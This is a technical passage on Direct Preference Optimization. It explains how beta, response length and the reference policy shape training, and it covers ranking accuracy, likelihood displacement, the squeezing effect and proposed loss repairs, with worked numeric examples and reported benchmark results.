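The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the effect of a given beta depends on response length. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen response by 0.01 and lowers that of every token in the rejected one by 0.01. The margin is 1 if both responses have 50 tokens and 10 if both have 500. With a beta of 0.1, the predicted preferences for the chosen response are 52.5% and 73.1%. Making the responses ten times longer has the same effect here as making beta ten times larger, so a beta that works for short summaries may be too large for long essays.

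Some losses divide each log-probability by the number of tokens. One of these is SimPO, a method without a reference policy, whose loss is

loss = −ln sigmoid(β × m − γ)

Here m is the chosen response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected one's, and γ is a fixed margin. For responses of 200 tokens, m is 1/200 of the difference between the summed log-probabilities, so beta has to be about 200 times larger to have the same effect inside the sigmoid. The usual range of 0.01 to 0.1 then becomes 2 to 20. This conversion is rough because SimPO also leaves out the reference policy and typical lengths vary between datasets.

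Sums can also create a length bias. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01. The log-ratios are 3 and 1, which gives a margin of 2, although the model has learned nothing about which tokens are better. Averaging over tokens would give a margin of 0. If the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be longer, the model can lower the summed loss by raising all token log-probabilities, without improving its answers.

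Liu and colleagues found that DPO can lengthen answers more directly, by lowering the probability of the token that ends a response. Among tokens that appeared often enough to measure, this one's probability fell the most. With a smaller beta, it fell further and the outputs were generally longer. At a beta of 0.01, the Mistral model's responses were about 75% longer than the SFT model's.

The loss does little to prevent this, because the end marker contributes only one term to a sum of hundreds. If its log-probability falls by 10, the marker becomes about 22,000 times less likely, but with a beta of 0.01, the response's implicit reward falls by only 0.1.

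### Different betas for different pairs

Using a single beta assumes that every label is equally reliable. If the noise scale s varies between pairs while the KL coefficient λ stays the same, beta = λ/s is larger for pairs with more reliable labels.

He and colleagues assign each pair its own beta before training. Three language models rate how much better the chosen response is and how confident they are that the label is right, both from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two ratings gives a score, and

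β = 0.03 + 0.27 × score

A clear factual error rated 0.8 with a confidence of 0.9 gets a beta of 0.22, while a doubtful difference in style rated 0.2 with a confidence of 0.5 gets 0.06. The default version uses three differently worded prompts for each rater, takes the median over the prompts and averages over the raters. The confidence rating fits the theory well, but the rating of the quality difference is harder to justify, because a bigger difference in quality should already show up as a bigger reward difference.

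Raising a pair's beta makes the slope of its loss steeper at first, but the slope also shrinks sooner as the margin grows. A pair with a beta of 0.3 starts with a slope of 0.15, ten times that of a pair with a beta of 0.03. The two slopes are about equal at a margin of 10, and by a margin of 20 the pair with the smaller beta has a slope 14 times as large. With a large beta, training therefore fits a pair early and then mostly stops increasing its margin. Giving the pair's loss a fixed weight couldn't reproduce this reversal, because it would scale the slope by the same factor at every margin.

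He and colleagues trained four models on 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before DPO | One tuned beta | Random betas | Rated betas, default | Rated betas, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.8% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.0% | 41.1% | 39.4% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7% | 32.6% | – | – | 31.2% |
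| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 34.8% | 32.0% | 34.2% | 34.2% |

The best version scored 1.07 points higher than a single tuned beta on Gemma and 0.10 higher on Qwen, but 0.61 lower on Llama and 1.34 lower on Mistral. These figures slightly overstate its performance because the researchers picked the best version using the same benchmark, from more options than the three betas they tried for ordinary DPO. On all three models with a result, the default version did slightly worse than a tuned beta but better than random betas, so the ratings probably carry some useful information. The method's main advantage is that it avoids a separate beta search for each model, although it requires several language-model ratings for every pair. The search used for comparison didn't include any beta below 0.1, where Liu and colleagues found their best results.

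Beta can also change from batch to batch. Chai raises it temporarily for batches where the model is uncertain which response is better, and separately adjusts it according to a running average of the measured KL divergence. The paper reports consistent improvements over fixed, scheduled and other adaptive betas. Like Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive penalty for RLHF, the second adjustment uses the measured divergence as feedback, which ordinary DPO lacks. In DPO, however, raising beta to limit the policy's drift also makes the next steps larger unless the optimiser cancels the change, so the policy could at first move further from the reference model.

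## What the reference policy contributes

DPO's derivation allows any reference policy that gives every response a nonzero probability, but developers normally use the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure in which the reference policy generates both responses to each prompt and people choose between them. Developers who reuse a public dataset can match this procedure most closely by using the SFT model that generated the dataset's responses as the reference policy.

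A mismatch between the reference policy and the model that wrote the responses matters because DPO learns only from the responses in its dataset. If the policy would almost never write either response in a pair, shifting probability from one to the other may do little to change what it writes. When the original SFT model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues therefore fine-tune another model on the chosen responses to use as the reference policy. They did this for dialogue, where an unknown large model had written the responses. Their summarisation experiment also had a small mismatch, since people had compared summaries from a different, though similarly trained, SFT model.

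This first step makes the model give the dataset's text a higher probability, but it doesn't teach the model which response in a pair is better. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, fine-tuned several pretrained models on chosen responses. This barely increased how often the models gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

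### The reference gap at the optimum

The reference gap is the reference policy's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The policy gap is the same difference for the trained policy. Taking logarithms of the earlier formula for the optimal policy's odds gives

policy gap = reference gap + (r(chosen) − r(rejected))/β

Suppose 80% of people prefer the chosen response, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.386, but the reference gap is −12. The reference policy is about 163,000 times as likely to write the rejected response. With a beta of 0.1, the reward difference adds 13.86 to the reference gap. The policy gap is then +1.86, so the optimal policy is about 6.4 times as likely to write the chosen response. With a beta of 0.2, the reward difference adds 6.93. The policy gap is then −5.07, so the rejected response is still about 159 times as likely.

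The implicit rewards differ by 1.386 in both cases, so DPO predicts the 80% preference correctly. But with a reference gap of −12, the policy itself ranks the pair correctly only if beta is below 0.116. For the policy to rank such a pair correctly, the preference must be at least 77% when beta is 0.1 and at least 92% when beta is 0.2.

Gaps of this size are common, partly because longer responses have lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.7, a chosen response only 34 tokens longer than the rejected one has a reference gap of about −12 from length alone.

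### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy, or how often a policy gives the chosen response the higher probability, differs from the accuracy of DPO's implicit rewards. When Liu and colleagues trained the Mistral model with a beta of 0.1, its ranking accuracy rose from 43.5% for the SFT model to only 49.5%, but its implicit rewards ranked 71.8% of validation pairs correctly.

Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of ten reference models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B, and found it was poor on all but one of the preference datasets they tried. Well-known models that had gone through RLHF or DPO mostly scored below 60%. The researchers then used the formula for the optimal policy to calculate how accurate these models would be if training had worked perfectly. This requires knowing what proportion of raters preferred each response, so they used AlpacaFarm, a dataset that includes several raters'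 votes.

The table compares the measured accuracy with the median ideal accuracy over a range of betas. The last two columns use the average log-probability per token, which reduces the effect of length.

| Model | Measured | Ideal | Measured, per token | Ideal, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
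| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The shortfalls, which range from 19 to 59 percentage points, probably overstate how badly training failed. The ideal figures assume perfect training on these pairs, but Zephyr's developers, for example, trained it on UltraFeedback. Chen and colleagues also treated unanimous votes as a preference rate just below 100%, which gives a huge reward difference. If only a few raters voted, the true rate could easily be 80% or 90%, and the ideal policy would then rank fewer pairs correctly.

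A second experiment avoids the first problem by looking at the training data itself. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, and followed a sample of 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily, mainly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference policy ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model began to overfit.

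The DPO loss shows why a wrong ranking is hard to reverse. The policy gap is zero when the margin equals minus the reference gap, so the policy ranks a pair correctly only if the pair's loss is at or below

−ln sigmoid(−β × reference gap)

The DPO loss on a pair starts at 0.693. With a beta of 0.1, it has to fall below 0.263 for the policy to give the preferred response the higher probability when the reference gap is −12, and below 0.007 when the gap is −50. If one response is preferred 80% of the time, the loss at the optimum is 0.223 when the label favors that response, which is low enough for the first pair but far too high for the second.

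A policy with low ranking accuracy isn't necessarily bad. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They also found that the hardest pairs to correct were much longer than the easy ones. During DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model's parameters moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

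### Does a wrong ranking break the link with RLHF?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent when the optimal policy favours a rejected response. Their main theorem states that the two methods have equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the dataset satisfies

reference gap > −(r(chosen) − r(rejected))/β

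By the gap equation, this means the optimal policy must favour every chosen response. In the example with a reference gap of −12, the condition holds when beta is 0.1 and fails when beta is 0.2.

The algebra doesn't support the "only if". Suppose a proportion p of labels favour response A over response B, and let u be beta times the difference between the policy gap and the reference gap. DPO's average loss on this pair is

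−p ln sigmoid(u) − (1 − p) ln sigmoid(−u)

For a pair of responses, let p be the probability that the first is preferred, and let u = beta × (policy gap − reference gap), where each gap is the first response's log-probability minus the second's. The slope of the expected DPO loss with respect to u is sigmoid(u) − p, which is zero when sigmoid(u) = p. Under the Bradley-Terry model, u then equals the reward difference. The policy gap is therefore the reference gap plus the reward difference divided by beta, as in RLHF, whether that sum is positive or negative.

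With a beta of 0.2, for instance, the average loss reaches its minimum of 0.500 at a policy gap of −5.07. Raising the gap to zero, where the policy would no longer favour the rejected response, increases the loss to 0.567. DPO and RLHF share this optimum, which ranks the pair wrongly. This result assumes a policy that can take any form and labels that reflect the true preference rates. A real network may not be able to reach the optimum, whether or not the condition holds.

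Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that DPO's substitution is valid whatever the sign of the policy gap. They argue instead that DPO's loss always falls as the gap grows, so DPO pushes the gap towards infinity while the RLHF optimum stays finite. Their argument holds only if every label for a pair favours the same response. In their proof of the "only if" part, they move the RLHF-optimal policy slightly towards the chosen response and show that the loss falls, but they count only labels for that response. They never use the assumption that the condition fails, and the same step would lower the loss on a pair that satisfied it.

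The proof of the "if" part, by contrast, treats the RLHF optimum as the maximum-likelihood fit, which requires labels in both directions. One-way labels, where the same response in a pair always wins, are also a problem for two-stage RLHF, because a reward model fitted to them has no finite optimum either. RLHF and DPO differ here only because the proof gives RLHF the true reward and DPO one-way labels.

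### What survives of the argument

The condition correctly identifies when KL-penalised training should leave a pair wrongly ranked. This is a limitation of the objective that RLHF and DPO share, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's optimal policy would also favour the rejected response. They are also right that the DPO loss can fall while the pair stays wrongly ranked, for example when the policy gap rises only from −12 to −5.

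The point about weak gradients is partly right. The weight on a pair's gradient is 0.5 at the start of training, however negative the reference gap is, but it shrinks as the policy gap approaches zero. For a reference gap of −12, the weight is 0.23 when the policy gap reaches zero if beta is 0.1, and 0.08 if beta is 0.2. Many wrongly ranked pairs may therefore stay wrong even when the optimal policy would rank them correctly.

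Yang and colleagues report that the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference policy and a beta of 0.1. The reference gaps had a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward difference divided by beta averaged only 0.20. That average implies a reward difference of 0.02, or a preference rate of 50.5%. The labels are unlikely to be that close to random, so the reward scores were probably on a different scale from Bradley-Terry rewards. If every pair instead had an 80% preference and the reference gaps were roughly normally distributed, the condition would still fail for about a third of pairs.

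### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues propose adding a bonus to the RLHF objective, equal to a coefficient γ times the average policy gap over the labelled pairs. The bonus rewards the policy for favouring chosen responses, whatever the reference policy favours. After an approximation, this leads to a margin loss that they call Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO):

loss = −ln sigmoid(β × margin − m)

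m = γ × (1/π_ref(chosen) + 1/π_ref(rejected))

Here m is largest for responses to which the reference policy assigns low probability. The formula can't sensibly use the probabilities of whole responses, since 1/π_ref is about 10³¹ for a 200-token response with a probability of 0.7 per token. The experiments used a γ of 0.25, presumably with rescaled probabilities. If the formula used the average probability per token, and that average were 0.7 for both responses, m would be 0.71.

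The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct after training on UltraFeedback prompts. Both benchmarks use an AI judge, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for length.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| ORPO | 17.3% | 21.7% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% |

CPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is small enough to be noise. Its lead on Arena-Hard is more convincing because the two methods' 90% confidence intervals just fail to overlap, but CPO's interval overlaps with SimPO's. Win rates also depend on γ. In a separate sweep with a newer judge, AlpacaEval 2 win rates were about 26% for γ values of 0.10 and 0.15, and between 31% and 34% for values from 0.20 to 0.40. The main experiments used 0.25, which was the best value in the sweep.

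CPO did much better than DPO when the reference policy was deliberately made bad. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the resulting model as the starting point and reference for training on the rest. DPO's win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, respectively, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This fits the gap equation, since an optimal DPO policy inherits much of a bad reference policy's ranking.

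It's less clear that CPO works by repairing the condition in the theorem. Yang and colleagues also tried ordinary DPO with every negative reference gap set to zero, which makes the condition hold for every pair. That version won 23.9% of comparisons, while CPO won 34.0%, so most of CPO's advantage over it must come from some other effect of the margin.

### Stronger reference policies

The reference policy doesn't have to be the model that training starts from. Liu and colleagues kept the same two 7-billion-parameter SFT models as starting points but replaced the reference policy with either Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 or Llama 3 70B Instruct. On their own, these two reference models scored 20.6% and 34.4% on AlpacaEval 2, well above both SFT models. The table shows the best win rate over several betas.

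| Starting model | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B SFT | 7.6% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Tülu 2 7B | 8.5% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

The strongest reference policy was not the best one for the Mistral model, and using Mistral Instruct as the reference policy made the Tülu model slightly worse than it had been before DPO. With that reference policy and a beta of 0.1 or less, Tülu produced degenerate text. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference policy must be similar to the model being trained. The two Mistral models share a base model, and Tülu 2 comes from Llama 2, an earlier model in the same family as Llama 3. The reference policy doesn't need the same tokenizer, because DPO only uses the log-probability of each whole response. Tülu's gain from Llama 3 is well within the noise, so the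 Mistral result is the main evidence for using a stronger reference policy.

Part of that gain probably comes from imitation. With a beta of 10, an 80% preference moves the ideal policy gap only 0.14 from the reference gap, so the loss mostly trains the policy to copy the reference policy's relative probabilities. The Mistral model still reached 18.7% with this beta. Its best score, 20.3% with a beta of 1, was about the same as the reference policy's score.

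### Updating the reference during training

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. If each round reaches its optimum under the same reward, every round adds the reward difference divided by beta to the policy gap. In the example with a reference gap of −12 and a beta of 0.2, the first round ends at −5.07. This becomes the new reference gap, and the second round ends at +1.86, the same gap that a single round with a beta of 0.1 would reach. Ackermann and colleagues show that, in general, k rounds with beta have the same optimal policy as one round with beta/k.

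Real training runs didn't match this prediction. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true rewards. One run used a beta of 0.3 and replaced the reference policy every 200 steps, while another used a beta of 0.06 and kept the original reference policy. At about the point where the two should have been equivalent, they scored similarly on the smaller reward model used in training, but the run that replaced its reference policy had a much higher true reward. Gradually lowering beta while keeping the original reference policy helped, but not as much.

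The table shows how often the large reward model preferred each policy's summaries to the reference summaries. GRPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Model | SFT only | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
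| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The formula describes only the policy that training would end with, so it can't explain a difference that depends on how training gets there. Ackermann and colleagues found that late in each round, the gradients shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses. They think resets steer training towards regions where small changes in the policy don't change the reward sharply. DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, which may be why resets made little difference to it. Another possible reason for the mismatch is that these runs put the KL penalty in the training loss, where GRPO's usual estimate of it has the wrong gradient.

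The benefit of resetting the reference policy may also be specific to summarisation. On the general instruction-following dataset where Ackermann and colleagues tested gradient regularisation, resets raised the smallest model's win rate by 0.5 points compared with a fixed reference policy, but lowered the two larger models' win rates by 0.5 and 3.6 points.

### Training without a reference

Leaving the reference policy out of DPO's loss is the same as setting every reference gap to zero. The optimal policy gap is then the reward difference divided by beta, so the optimal policy ranks every pair as the majority does. For an 80% preference and a beta of 0.2, the policy gap is +6.93, however unlikely the chosen response was under the SFT model.

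But removing the reference policy also removes the pressure on the model to keep writing normal text. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss without a reference policy corresponds to maximising reward plus an entropy bonus, the same objective that produced nonsense in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues compared this loss with DPO on the Mistral model. They also tried a third loss, in which the reference is the SFT model's probability for the response without the prompt. Its implicit reward measures how much more likely the prompt makes the response.

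| Loss | Best beta | AlpacaEval 2 | Ranking accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 7.6% | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.8% | 69.7% | 745 |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.6% | 60.2% | 389 |

The model trained without a reference policy had the best ranking accuracy of the three trained models but the lowest win rate, and its responses were twice as long as the DPO model's. Liu and colleagues traced the length to the token that ends a response. Training without a reference policy changed that token's probability more than DPO did, but the change differed less between chosen and rejected responses.

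Chen and colleagues trained a Pythia model with each of nine factors multiplying the reference gap, ranging from 0, which removes the reference policy from the loss, to 2, with 1 being ordinary DPO. Ranking accuracy and win rate were positively correlated when the reference policy had more influence. When the parameters had moved far from their starting values, higher ranking accuracy went with a lower win rate.

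Practical methods that drop the reference policy replace it with something else. ORPO adds a supervised loss on the chosen responses, so training keeps raising their probability while separating them from the rejected ones. SimPO relies on its per-token average log-probabilities and fixed margin. Neither method is derived from the KL-penalised objective, so they lack DPO's theoretical link to RLHF.

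In Yang and colleagues' comparison, SimPO did about as well as DPO on both benchmarks and ORPO did much worse. ORPO's result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that DPO beats ORPO once beta is well tuned. SimPO's result suggests that good responses don't require a reference policy in the loss, at least on these benchmarks. However, Yang and colleagues started every method from the same instruction-tuned model, and limited training can keep a policy fairly close to its starting point even if no term in the loss does so.

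## Falling likelihoods and over-optimisation under the DPO loss

Suppose a policy starts as a copy of its reference policy, with log-probabilities of −20 for the chosen response and −18 for the rejected one, and training lowers these to −25 and −40. The log-ratios are −5 and −22, so the margin is 17. With a beta of 0.1, the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.168, but the policy is now about 150 times less likely to produce the chosen response.

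The loss depends only on the margin, which has no upper limit when every label favours the same response.

### Where the probability goes

When both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely, because probabilities add up to 1. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". They consider it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

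In their simplest experiment, each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on a single randomly selected prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen, rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
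|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

Of the four falls, only the largest, in the first row, was harmless, because the probability went to tokens such as lower-case "yes". Earlier papers had blamed limited model capacity or interactions among many pairs and tokens, but neither seems a likely explanation when there is only one pair of one-token answers.

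Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how the output layer scores tokens. Each token has its own vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with h, the vector that the network computes for the current position. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a pair of one-token answers, DPO moves h in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

In a toy example, "No" has the list (2, 1), "Never" has (3, 0) and "Yes" has (−2, 1), so h moves in the direction (−1, 1). The table shows the effect of moving h from (0.5, 3) to (0, 3.5).

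| Token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 4 | 82% | 3.5 | 49% |
| Never (rejected) | 1.5 | 7% | 0 | 1% |
| Yes | 2 | 11% | 3.5 | 49% |

The log-odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 2.5 to 3.5, so the loss falls. But the first number in the list is large for both tokens, so moving h away from "Never" also lowers the score of "No" and raises that of "Yes". The theory predicts that the chosen token's likelihood falls more steeply the more closely its list aligns with the rejected token's. It covers changes to the tokens' lists as well as to h, but it assumes that every h can be adjusted freely and describes only the direction of change at one moment in training.

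### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the values of h over all the positions in each response. Writing H⁺ for the chosen response's total and H⁻ for the rejected one's, they define a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity):

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, took subsets of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each subset. The chosen responses' log-probabilities fell more on subsets with higher scores, and rose on the lowest-scoring subset. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a cause, did not predict the falls.

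Pairs with high scores often have a longer rejected response, because almost all the products between values of h are positive and a longer response contributes more of them. The researchers therefore divided the score by length before using it to filter data.

### Training a model to refuse

The same paper's most worrying result comes from safety training. The researchers started with instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, which already refused most unsafe prompts. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model identified the refusals. If only one response was a refusal, it was labelled as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

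DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the test prompts. Pairs of refusals resemble the pair "No" and "Never", where lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the chosen one. The reward model's tie-breaking doesn't explain the drops, since breaking ties at random gave similar results. A trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain them either, because the training rewarded only refusal.

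Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates above their starting values. Keeping up to 15% had a similar effect, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept. The low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal, so selecting such pairs directly might work about as well here. CHES would be more useful for data without such obvious categories.

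Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement is common. DPO has improved many general-purpose models, which suggests that the displaced probability often goes to acceptable responses.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another mechanism. When a gradient step pushes down one token, it raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely of these gains the most.

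Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one, the rejected token. A step of size 2 raises the first three scores by 1.4, 0.4 and 0.18 and lowers the last by 1.98. The new probabilities are 87.4%, 9.2%, 3.3% and 0.04%. The rejected token loses about 1 percentage point, but the top token gains 17, mostly from the other two tokens, which were not rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and show that it is worse when the rejected token was already unlikely.

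While the two responses share the same text, the chosen response's gradient contains the same terms with the opposite sign, so these side effects cancel. Only the effect of similar tokens that Razin and colleagues describe remains. After the texts diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different contexts, and the terms no longer cancel.

To see the effect in practice, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrased versions of both, and several other kinds of text. All of these became less likely during DPO, as probability moved to the model's most likely tokens. The total log-probability of the most likely token at each position along the chosen response rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, whereas SFT had raised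 the log-probability of the chosen responses only from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and concentrating probability on them may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

### When a fall is harmless

Some fall in the chosen responses' likelihood is to be expected if the reference policy learned from similar responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out that chosen responses then resemble samples from the reference policy. For such samples,

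average log-ratio = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This average is zero when training starts and negative once the policy has changed, which it must do to improve. The approximation is rough because chosen responses are usually somewhat better than the reference policy's typical ones.

On held-out summaries, the paper plotted win rates against how far the likelihood of the chosen responses had fallen. Win rates rose at first as the likelihood fell, then declined once the fall passed a certain point. A falling likelihood is therefore a poor reason by itself to stop training. Sampling from the policy is a better check, because it shows which responses have become more likely.

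### Repairs

The most direct repair is to add a likelihood term for the chosen response:

loss = −ln sigmoid(β × margin) − α ln π(chosen)

Unlike DPO's push on the chosen response, this term's push doesn't weaken as the margin grows. But the chosen log-probability can still fall a lot if α is small. In the opening example, the DPO loss fell by 0.525 while the chosen log-probability fell by 5, so the combined loss would have risen only if α exceeded 0.105. In the refusal experiment, adding such a term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more.

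*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) proposes DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty to the DPO loss only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. It subtracts a coefficient λ times the fall in log-probability from the margin inside the sigmoid. With λ = 5, the opening example's margin of 17 becomes 17 − 25 = −8, and the loss rises from 0.693 to 1.171 instead of falling. One drawback is that the penalty also applies to harmless falls.

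Ren and Sutherland change the SFT stage rather than the DPO loss, training on both the chosen and the rejected responses. This raises the likelihood of the rejected responses before DPO lowers it. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the ordinary one. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. After six epochs, it won 67% and 54%, so the gain is uncertain.

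### Changing the divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause of falling likelihoods in the KL penalty. If t is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's, the KL divergence is the average of t ln t over the reference policy's responses. The value of t ln t is zero at t = 1 and negative between 0 and 1, with a minimum of −0.368 at t = 1/e ≈ 0.368, but its average is never negative.

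However, the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, making those responses less likely reduces the penalty, and shifting their probability to responses outside the dataset adds none. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, every optimal policy gives each dataset response at most 36.8% of its reference probability.

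This shows that the loss is compatible with an objective that favours displacement, but not that training follows that objective. The bound also guarantees a fall of only 1 in log-probability, so it can't explain the much larger falls seen in some experiments.

Replacing t ln t with another function f(t) gives another DPO-like loss, in which the derivative of f replaces the log-ratio. Pipano and colleagues show that, for reasonably smooth functions, the derivation works if and only if the derivative goes to minus infinity as t approaches 0. Earlier work had also required f to be convex, meaning that its graph never curves downwards. To resist displacement, f should have its minimum at t = 1 or higher. The researchers chose (ln t)²/2, which is not convex but meets both conditions. In the resulting method, SquaredPO, the implicit reward is

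β × (ln t)/t

If the rejected response's log-probability falls by 3 and beta is 0.1, its implicit reward is −6.0, compared with −0.3 in DPO. Even if the chosen response's log-probability hasn't changed, the loss is already only 0.002, so training does little to push the rejected response down further.

### Gating the push on rejected responses

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the push on a rejected response once the response has become very unlikely. They multiply its log-ratio by a gate:

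g = sigmoid(50 × (s − 0.1))

Here s is the geometric mean of the policy's probabilities for the response's tokens. For a rejected response of 20 tokens, the gate is 0.85 at a log-probability of −40 and 0.08 at −60. Training treats the gate as a constant when computing gradients, so it doesn't train the policy to change the gate's value. Shrinking the rejected term also reduces the margin inside the sigmoid, which keeps the gradient on the chosen response large for longer.

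The table shows changes in log-probability for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 5,000 pairs from Bai and colleagues' data. DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term for all pairs together, and Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets.

| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
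| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Ren and Sutherland's repair didn't stop the likelihood of the chosen responses from falling here, although it made the likelihood of unrelated responses fall less. Cal-DPO did nearly as well as gating, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on detecting unlikely responses. Every method that kept the likelihood of the chosen responses roughly stable also produced a much smaller margin than DPO. Mouiche and Bahi report that gated models also did better in pairwise comparisons of their responses, across several models and losses, but the table measures only likelihoods.

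*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser instead. It attributes squeezing to fast movement in directions where the loss curves sharply, and argues that an optimiser that avoids sharp curvature reduces the effect.

Weakening the push on rejected responses may hurt generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO's gradient into the part that raises the likelihood of chosen responses and the part that lowers the likelihood of rejected ones, then measures whether each pushes the model towards better performance on tasks outside the training data. Lowering rejected responses worked against that performance early in training, while raising chosen responses did so later. The paper suggests that lowering rejected responses may help explain why DPO generalises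 better than SFT. A gate that closes late in training could therefore remove a useful signal.

### One label per pair

None of these fixes directly addresses unanimous labels. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the observed preference for the chosen response is always 100%, even if only 80% of people would agree. Collecting a few more labels per pair only partly helps. If 80% of people prefer A, three labellers will all pick A 51% of the time.

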